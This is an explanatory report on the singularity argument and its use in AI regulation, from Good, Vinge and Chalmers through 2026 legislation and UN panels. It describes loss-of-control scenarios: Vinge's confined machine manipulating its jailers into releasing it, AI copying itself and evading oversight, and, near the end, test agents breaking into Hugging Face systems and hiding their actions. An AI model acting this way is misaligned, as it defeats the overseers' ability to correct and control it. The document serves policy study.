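# The technological singularity as a reason for international AI regulation

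## What is the singularity argument for regulating AI?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, would be too fast for humans to predict or steer. Mathematicians and computer scientists first discussed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and science-fiction writers and futurists later popularized it. Some people now argue that if artificial intelligence (AI) may one day improve itself so fast that humans can no longer steer events, governments should agree on rules for it now, while they still can.

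People who believe a singularity is coming do not necessarily support regulating AI. Some of the idea's best-known advocates have thought that laws against it are useless or that delaying it is a mistake. The terminology is also confusing, because officials seldom say "singularity" and instead speak of superintelligence, loss of control or recursive self-improvement, which refer to different parts of the idea.

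### Three meanings of "singularity"

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress, which seemed to approach a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, not machines more intelligent than their makers. Later writers have used the word for at least three ideas, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group he founded.

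One idea is accelerating change, whose chief advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so the pace of change keeps rising. In the strong version, it rises along curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period of change so fast and far-reaching that it permanently alters human existence. He expected it before the middle of this century. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he wrote that growth would stay finite and would only seem to rupture history, at least to people who had not merged with their machines.

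Vinge used "singularity" in a different sense, to mean a future that nobody can foresee. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. Minds that did the same at far higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and our models of the future would stop working. Yudkowsky gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did.

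An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Human minds have produced all technology so far, but once technology can produce better minds than ours, those minds can produce even better ones.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these ideas support one another while the strong versions conflict. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that smarter minds would do nothing unforeseeable and would not speed up the trend. If progress does follow smooth curves, a government can estimate when a dangerous system will arrive and schedule legislation accordingly. If the future cannot be predicted, that may be a reason for caution, but it does not help a government choose a rule. An intelligence explosion has a mechanism,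 and governments can regulate parts of it, such as the handing over of AI research to AI systems. The case for regulation therefore rests mostly on Good's idea, though much of its urgency comes from Vinge's.

In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning, which is that a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) used the word this way in *Can Intelligence Explode?* A simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum of two, one, a half, a quarter and all the later terms is four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter thought that the laws of physics would probably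 prevent this, but that computers are so far from physical limits that the world could change almost beyond recognition first. The argument for regulation doesn't require anything to become infinite. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's loop to be the core sense of the word whether or not that happens, and most later writers have followed this looser usage.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

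Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require only that AGI match the median person. They still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing systems already are.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at Go does not qualify, because its skill is narrow. Definitions differ on how far beyond humans a system must be. Chalmers suggested a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes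 perhaps ten times sooner. A treaty that banned "superintelligence" without specifying a test for it would let its parties choose among these definitions.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process behind an intelligence explosion, occurs when each AI system helps make a more capable successor. It doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues include AI that designs a better next generation, AI whose output is used to train the next generation, and groups of AI agents that divide up work and use the savings to grow further. Weak forms, in which AI tools speed up human researchers, already exist. In the dramatic form, people no longer take part in the research. Even then, the speed depends on which parts of the work AI takes over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through software alone from slower loops that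 also need new chip designs or new chip factories.

Drafters of rules have to allow for these three things happening separately. RSI might start before AGI. Chalmers noted that a system well below human level overall could in principle set off the loop if it was good enough at improving itself or designing successors. A rule that took effect only at AGI could then come too late. Superintelligence might also arrive without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe other routes to it, including scaling up computing power and data, and large collectives of cooperating AIs.

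### Good's machine and its condition

Good developed his argument over several years. In Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he already described a machine that designs a better machine, and he called the result an "explosion". He thought it could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

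Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps in more detail. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's intelligence would be mainly a matter of expense, and a "baby Newton" would cost only a little more. People would educate that machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good also wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine in the world, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to join together. His guess for the date was 1978.

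In a widely quoted passage of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people ever need to make.

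Part of the argument is true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual also surpasses them at designing machines. The definition doesn't determine how fast machines would improve after that. Each better designer might find an equally large improvement to make, or improvements might get harder to find.

Good's claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ended his quotation just before these words, and an essay carried by Gizmodo complained that writers on the subject almost always leave them out. The condition matters a great deal for regulation because Good expected people to learn from the machine how to control it, which works only if the machine already cooperates. If it doesn't, the result is what people now call loss of control, in which they can no longer correct,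 restrain or shut down an AI system.

Yet Good opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. According to a note quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online encyclopedia article, he later suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", and he thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

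### Vinge's doubt about laws

Vinge had reached a similar view in 1993. At a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Besides AI, he considered three other routes to it: computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

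Vinge quoted Good's passage, including its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, but he did not believe the condition would be met. He argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would control it. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers could, over years of its own time, devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to its release. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a weaker machine, and competitors would prefer the stronger one.

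He gave the same reason against laws. He argued that all advances in automation bring such great economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He added that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

Vinge's argument that a ban only lets "someone else" get there first supports less than he claimed. That someone has to be outside the law, so the argument is strong against a ban in one country but weaker against a ban that all the serious competitors have accepted and can verify. Vinge considered frightened governments, but not governments bound by an agreement that lets each check that the others comply. He might well have answered that secret projects would get through. Still, his objection to national law is a large part of the case for international law,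 and advocates of regulation have adopted his account of competition while rejecting his fatalism. He also left them a small opening by writing that people initiate the process and have the freedom to set its initial conditions, though it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

### Chalmers's numbered version

Good's reasoning fits into one paragraph, which makes it easy to accept or dismiss without much thought. Chalmers rewrote it as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. In outline:

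1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence.

It follows that there will be superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. He supported the first by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second assumes that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can then improve, such as machine learning, and the third is Good's loop.

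Chalmers identified the loop's weak point as an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 per cent gain instead makes possible only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the gains compound to about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. He thought this was perhaps the most serious objection of its kind, but he found the thesis plausible on any intuitive measure of intelligence.

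He also showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough that gains in some ability, such as programming, lead to further gains in that ability. People care about explosions in particular abilities, he wrote, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world, and a runaway gain in programming need not bring all of them. Regulators therefore also have to ask which other abilities would rise along with programming skill, because a leap in a harmless ability is not a reason for a treaty.

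Each premise of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or active prevention, which Chalmers said could be legal, financial or military. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to create such systems, or a will to prevent their creation, though he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Regulation is therefore one of the things that might stop or delay a singularity in his argument. Whether anyone should use it is a separate question. Chalmers asked which constraints on the design of AI would be good in principle, but he largely set aside the practical problem of imposing them.

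### From a prediction to a policy

The argument for regulation starts from that gap. It needs some claims that are in neither Good nor Chalmers, and in explicit form it has five premises:

1. AI that improves AI could produce a very fast leap in what AI can do.
2. The leap could do grave and irreversible harm.
3. Once the leap begins, it is too late to make rules.
4. No state can deal with it alone.
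5. Measures available now would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

Therefore states should agree on rules now.

The first premise is weaker than any claim in Chalmers. It requires only that a leap has a probability too large to ignore, so a critic who finds an explosion unlikely has not refuted it. But the less likely the leap is, the less a government should sacrifice to guard against it, which makes the fifth premise harder to defend.

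Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because a fast leap could in principle bring either great benefits or disaster. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and the end of the human race among the possible dangers. Premise 3 depends on how fast the leap is and how much warning there would be. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, which would leave a parliament no time to act, while a leap that took five years would leave some.

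The fifth premise is that the measures would work and that their benefits would justify their drawbacks. These measures range from safety duties that begin at a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability, to pacing, which means deliberately slowing development so that safeguards can keep up. Vinge denied that prohibition would work. People who expect a singularity also disagree about whether the drawbacks are justified. In 2023 Kurzweil, the leading popularizer of the singularity, published an essay called *Don't delay AI development for large language models*.

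Officials rarely state all five premises, so it helps to identify the ones they rely on. A minister who warns of recursive self-improvement is relying on premise 1, and one who warns of loss of control is relying on premise 2, which could be true even if AI advanced slowly. The word "superintelligence" doesn't specify how quickly AI would reach that level. Someone who fears a superintelligence that develops gradually over thirty years has little reason to rely on premise 3 and may reasonably prefer to write the rules as evidence comes in.

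Denying even one premise can change the policy altogether. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 but rejects premise 4, because they think their own country can manage the danger by itself, has strong reason to act quickly but no reason to negotiate. They will favour strict national rules, or a national race to build the most powerful system before a rival does. Chalmers met a form of this reasoning when he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. The consensus was that the United States government would not try to prevent such AI, despite the risks, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. The reasoning he recorded does not include the possibility of an agreement that would also bind the foreign power.

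## How did policymakers use the argument before 2026?

Before 2026, officials used the parts of the argument that suited them, and they did so in four ways. Some cited the danger as a reason for common rules. Others cited it as a reason to win a race, much as the cadets at West Point had done with Chalmers. Some raised it only to set it aside, and many warned of it without proposing any measure that would bind a company or a state. Britain's government did several of these things at once in the autumn of 2023.

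### A distant worry, 2016 to 2021

In October 2016, the White House addressed the argument in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A committee from across the United States government described Good's loop, the "intelligence explosion" or "singularity" to which it might lead, and a worst case in which humans lose control of their destiny or even go extinct. The committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

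One reason was that the committee agreed with private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. In a footnote, it doubted that explosive growth in intelligence was likely or even possible, since machines might keep improving gradually after they surpassed people. The committee also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely address existing security, privacy and safety risks and fund long-term research. That holds only if AGI is far off. If a leap might come within a few years, the two sets of policies would differ, because no government would negotiate limits on AI research with a rival power merely to protect privacy.

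President Barack Obama reasoned similarly. The World Economic Forum (2016) quoted his remark that most people were worrying about their jobs and not about the singularity. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes more of the interview. Obama thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out. He was denying that rules would come too late, but he left open whether a leap could happen at all.

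The committee asked researchers how a government could tell that AGI was getting close. Some said to look for a single system that copes with ever broader and messier tasks, such as a robot that can do all the routine cleaning in a house. Others suggested looking for a single method that does the work of several separate ones, or for progress on transfer learning, which means applying what a system learned in one task to a new one. Within about six years, one method, the large language model, could handle translation, programming and answering questions. But the committee had not tied any duty or decision to these milestones, as a capability threshold does, so reaching them changed nothing in the law.

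The European Parliament began with a strong version of the argument and adopted a weaker one. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for the legal affairs committee. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If people did not prepare, this could threaten their control over their own creation, and perhaps the survival of the species. This is close to a full argument for early action. The version that members adopted under the same title in February 2017 (European Parliament, 2017) keeps only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Members also dropped Delvaux's prospect of "virtually unbounded prosperity", so the adopted text mentions neither of the outcomes that Good had foreseen, utopia and extermination.

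Delvaux and the full Parliament agreed to begin with civil liability, or who pays when a robot does damage. They also agreed on the gradual approach of Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration. Gradualism suits a danger that grows slowly enough for lawmakers to learn from it. However, members insisted that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times. They asked for research on long-term risks and for safety evaluations before products reached the market, in line with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protective action when the possible harm is grave or irreversible. But evaluations before sale would miss the case that worried Good, because an AI could improve AI inside a laboratory without ever going on sale. The resolution had no legal force, because it only asked the European Commission to propose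 a law.

The UK government used stronger language in its *National AI Strategy* (2021). Ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those of people, and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. The reference to unforeseeable change is closer to Vinge than to Good. Ministers noted that forecasters since the 1950s had kept saying that what they promised was about 20 years away, but added that concern about safety was no longer confined to the fringes of the field.

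The actions that followed were all ways for the government to learn more. The Office for AI would coordinate assessments of long-term risk, and officials would set up horizon scanning within six months. Work with defence staff and researchers on preventing catastrophic risks was planned for the next twelve months and beyond. AI developers did not have to do anything new, and ministers promised them the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world. The strategy was therefore one of the warnings that came without binding measures, though monitoring was reasonable for a government that expected years of notice.

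### The alarm of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and heads of government soon began discussing the subject. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politicians quoted the statement for the rest of the year.

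In June 2023, António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, backed a proposal from some AI executives for a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Inquirer Business' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). His wording was looser than the headline. China Daily (2023) quoted him as "favorable to the idea" of an agency "inspired by" the nuclear one.

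UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and that the technology required a universal approach (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). His case that states could not manage these risks alone did not depend on AI improving itself, and he did not argue that it would.

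The same speech contains good reasons to doubt the nuclear model. Guterres said that powerful AI was already in the hands of the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world almost without trace, and that private companies led the field. He now listed two more models for the new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA sends inspectors, while the climate panel summarizes research and has no power over anyone, so a state could welcome a body "inspired by" all three without accepting inspections. The only binding treaty he gave a date for, 2026, was on autonomous weapons.

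Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised a different problem at the meeting. He said that no standards or even best practices existed for testing frontier systems for misuse and safety, and that a failed approach to regulation would begin with grand ideas unsupported by measurement. This bears on whether useful measures were available, since inspectors need to know what to look for.

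Guterres used a more dramatic phrase at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, when he named the "runaway development" of AI without guard rails as a serious, even existential threat, alongside climate change (*At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*). He was describing what companies do when governments fail to restrain them, although the phrase sounds like an intelligence explosion. His examples were inequality, privacy and human rights. He made a modest request for a threat of that scale, asking governments and companies for risk management frameworks and for monitoring of future harms.

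### Britain's two answers and the Bletchley Declaration

Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, came closer to making the full argument than any other minister of the time. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2023 that the leading companies openly aimed to build superintelligence and that some of their staff thought it only a few years away (Dowden 2023, *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*). He named losing control of the machines among the most serious risks. He said that governments had usually regulated new technology after the fact, but that this time they had to develop the rules alongside the technology, and that the most important actions would be international.

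Dowden rejected the idea of slowing AI development. He did not believe that anyone could "hold back the tide", because companies and countries had already begun a global race. Vinge had reached the same conclusion thirty years earlier, also because of competition. Dowden held that governments could agree on safety without limiting the speed of development. This may be workable if the danger lies in how people use AI, but it is harder to defend if the danger is that progress becomes too fast for any government to follow.

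Five weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a different answer. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he described loss of control to "super intelligence" as one of the most unlikely but extreme cases. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that leaders had to act, because the consequences would be serious if it did. But he refused to "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

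Sunak saw uncertainty about AI as a reason to learn more before regulating, whereas Dowden had argued that its rapid progress was a reason to start writing rules. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million already invested in a government taskforce, and proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. He also defended inviting China to the summit that Britain was about to host, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the expert panel, and its first full report, in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control was.

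The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not, and that the dangers included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also agreed that many of the risks were international by nature.

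The declaration presented the danger as urgent but required no specific action. It did not mention superintelligence or AI that improves itself. The countries promised to build a shared scientific understanding and to develop their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They only encouraged developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous abilities.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The promises were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Ministers from more than two dozen countries also named an AI system's ability to evade human oversight, including by copying itself without permission, as a possible source of severe risk.

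### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials in these years talked about control and rarely about a singularity. At the Security Council debate in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun asked states to prevent risks beyond human control and to make sure that humanity could press the pause button at critical moments. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, released that October, called for AI that stays under human control and for a larger UN role. It also opposed countries forming exclusive groups or obstructing others' access to AI, which was plainly aimed at American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. On this account, common rules would protect China's development as well as everyone's safety.

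In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework listed the risk that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, replicate itself and try to seize control from people. It described loss of control more vividly than most Western governments had, but it was guidance for developers and carried no penalties. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, with much of the emphasis on sharing the technology with poorer countries.

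These statements show that China had publicly accepted two of the argument's premises: that AI might escape control and that states should respond together. They leave open whether China would accept inspectors in its laboratories, and no Western government tested this with a formal offer in these years.

### What became law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about how AI is used. The proposal sorted AI systems by the threat they posed to health, safety and fundamental rights. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT was released, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

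Those later rules do cover loss of control, but indirectly. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The articles that impose these duties do not mention superintelligence or loss of control. Examples of the risks appear in a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties. The recital repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The second example is close to recursive self-improvement, even though the law began with hiring software and toys.

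A code of practice published in July 2025 added more detail. Companies may follow it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By the end of 2025, European law therefore required the makers of the largest models to look for and reduce some of the dangers in the argument. It did not limit how fast anyone could advance AI, and the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

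The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed. The parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or those acting for them use AI, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The treaty doesn't deal with superintelligence. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, which would probably include a government's own race to build powerful AI.

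American rules were less durable. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order's definition of dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model escaping its developer's control, and developers must also consider models they use only internally. Of the laws passed by the end of 2025, this one came closest to regulating work inside the laboratory, where Good's loop would begin.

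### A reason to race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a race to AGI instead of international regulation. It asked Congress to fund a programme to develop and acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission described AGI as a system that equals or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which this report would call superintelligence. It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies.

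The commission assumed that such a system would be enormously powerful, and its main fear was that China would get one first. Its recommendation barely addressed loss of control. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered almost no evidence that the Chinese government was itself racing to AGI. If it was not, the United States would be racing by choice rather than necessity. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also supports the commission's case less than it appears to, because the project's scientists could control when their bomb went off, while the argument about superintelligence starts from doubt that anyone could control such a system. Congress had not created the programme by the end of 2025.

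At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, Vice President JD Vance argued against excessive AI regulation without relying on claims about superintelligence. Vance said the speech was about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said the United States would keep its lead and wanted other countries to build on American technology. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

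Vance set the danger aside and urged a race in the same speech, whereas the White House committee of 2016 had weighed the argument and judged it premature. He gave no estimate of when AI might outrun its makers or how likely that was. He treated talk of safety mainly as an obstacle, and sometimes as a way for established companies to keep out competitors. It is fair to suspect this of a company that lobbies for rules, but the suspicion does not establish whether the risk is real.

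### The UN's answer and the campaigns of late 2025

The United Nations chose the mildest of the models Guterres had listed. In September 2024 his advisory body did not yet recommend an international AI agency, but said states might need one with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more acute. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. Both deal only with non-military AI and have no power to inspect laboratories.

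A bolder proposal came from outside the UN's official bodies. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of its former presidents, commissioned a report on the transition to AGI from an expert panel. The futures researcher Jerome Glenn chaired the panel, whose members included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In its 2025 report, the panel accepted nearly every premise of the argument. The experts thought AGI might arrive within the decade, feared irreversible harm, and wanted international governance in place beforehand. They asked for a special session of the General Assembly, an observatory to give early warning, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention and a study of whether to set up a UN agency. As former presidents, the council's members could not put these requests to a vote.

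Two public campaigns then pressed governments directly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025, during the General Assembly's opening weeks, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that meaningful human control would become harder in the coming years. They asked governments to agree on international red lines (things that AI must never do or that no one may do with it) and to have them operating, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call left the choice of lines to governments, but its organizers suggested examples, including AI command of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. A government could therefore support the campaign because of harms unrelated to a singularity.

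The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. This was the most direct use of the argument as a reason for rules. The prohibition would have reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to show safety before they went ahead. The signatories did not specify a test for superintelligence, a deadline or an enforcing body, or say whether one country should impose the ban alone or wait for the others.

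## What did governments do with the argument in 2026?

In 2026 a few legislators took up the ban on superintelligence that campaigners had demanded the previous October, but heads of government preferred milder measures. At the United Nations in September, supporters of controls mostly cited what AI systems had already done, and only occasionally the prospect of AI that improves itself. The United States rejected international control, then agreed with China that each would warn the other of serious incidents. By early December none of this had put a binding limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

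### Legislators who wanted a ban

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence had not specified who should impose their ban. In February 2026, as officials gathered in New Delhi for that year's AI summit, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, proposed that Britain organize it. He wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should work with other states towards a pause on the signatories' terms.

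Hunt relied on loss of control and did not mention an intelligence explosion. He cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the government's AI Security Institute, which had warned that, in the worst case, people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. He also pointed to competition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined, and Hunt saw no sign that companies would manage this on their own.

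Hunt answered the objection that great powers will race anyway by arguing that a government that builds superintelligence into its armed forces may lose control of its own weapons, which no nation wants. This gives each state a selfish reason to stop racing, but only if it already thinks loss of control is likely. A government that expects to stay in control still has a reason to build superintelligence first.

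Hunt's precedents were a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. Both covered existing weapons that inspectors could find and count. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and developers train the models that might lead to one on the same kind of computers they use for ordinary commercial products.

In Canada, the campaign group ControlAI got legislators from rival parties to sign a short statement. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists the signatories as Liberal and Conservative members of parliament, seven senators, an independent, and a Bloc Québécois member who signed on behalf of the party's MPs. The signatories compared the risk of extinction to that of nuclear war and asked Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. President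 Ronald Reagan used that phrase in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

The Canadians wanted several states to act together and to check on one another, two matters that the 2025 statement had left open. Their definition of superintelligent systems is harder to use. It covers systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability, and an inspector would need to recognize such a system before it did any of those things.

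In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor list is an attempt to catch systems before they become superintelligent, but as the headline suggests, it may also cover systems that people already use.

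In November Casar named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. The ban would regulate the process in Good's argument, while the September bill would regulate the result, so the ban could apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. It would still need to distinguish AI that helps researchers, which is now common, from AI that replaces them. Both proposals are for national laws, which leaves them open to Vinge's objection. Neither had become law by early December.

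### The scientific panel's warnings

The UN's new scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grew, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The experts estimated that the complexity of tasks AI could handle was doubling every four to seven months. They expected self-improving AI to spread through the economy over time, but they did not base their warning on this.

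The experts instead described an "evidence dilemma", according to The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Governments need good evidence to regulate well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to make the important decisions. This is a form of the claim that rules would come too late, but it requires only steady progress in AI, not a sudden leap, provided that research on the risks is slower. However, a government that acts before it has the evidence may choose the wrong rule, and the experts did not claim to know the right one.

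A few days later, on 6 and 7 July, governments held the first of the UN's annual dialogues on AI. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes Guterres telling delegates in Geneva that AI could "compress decades of development into years", which he meant as a hope for poor countries. Those who fear an intelligence explosion worry about rapid change of this kind when people are no longer directing it.

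The panel's second publication was about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents that summer. On 21 September, in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

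The experts offered two explanations. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better practice could fix. They also suggested a more serious cause, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If so, safeguards that work today may fail against agents that can understand and plan around them.

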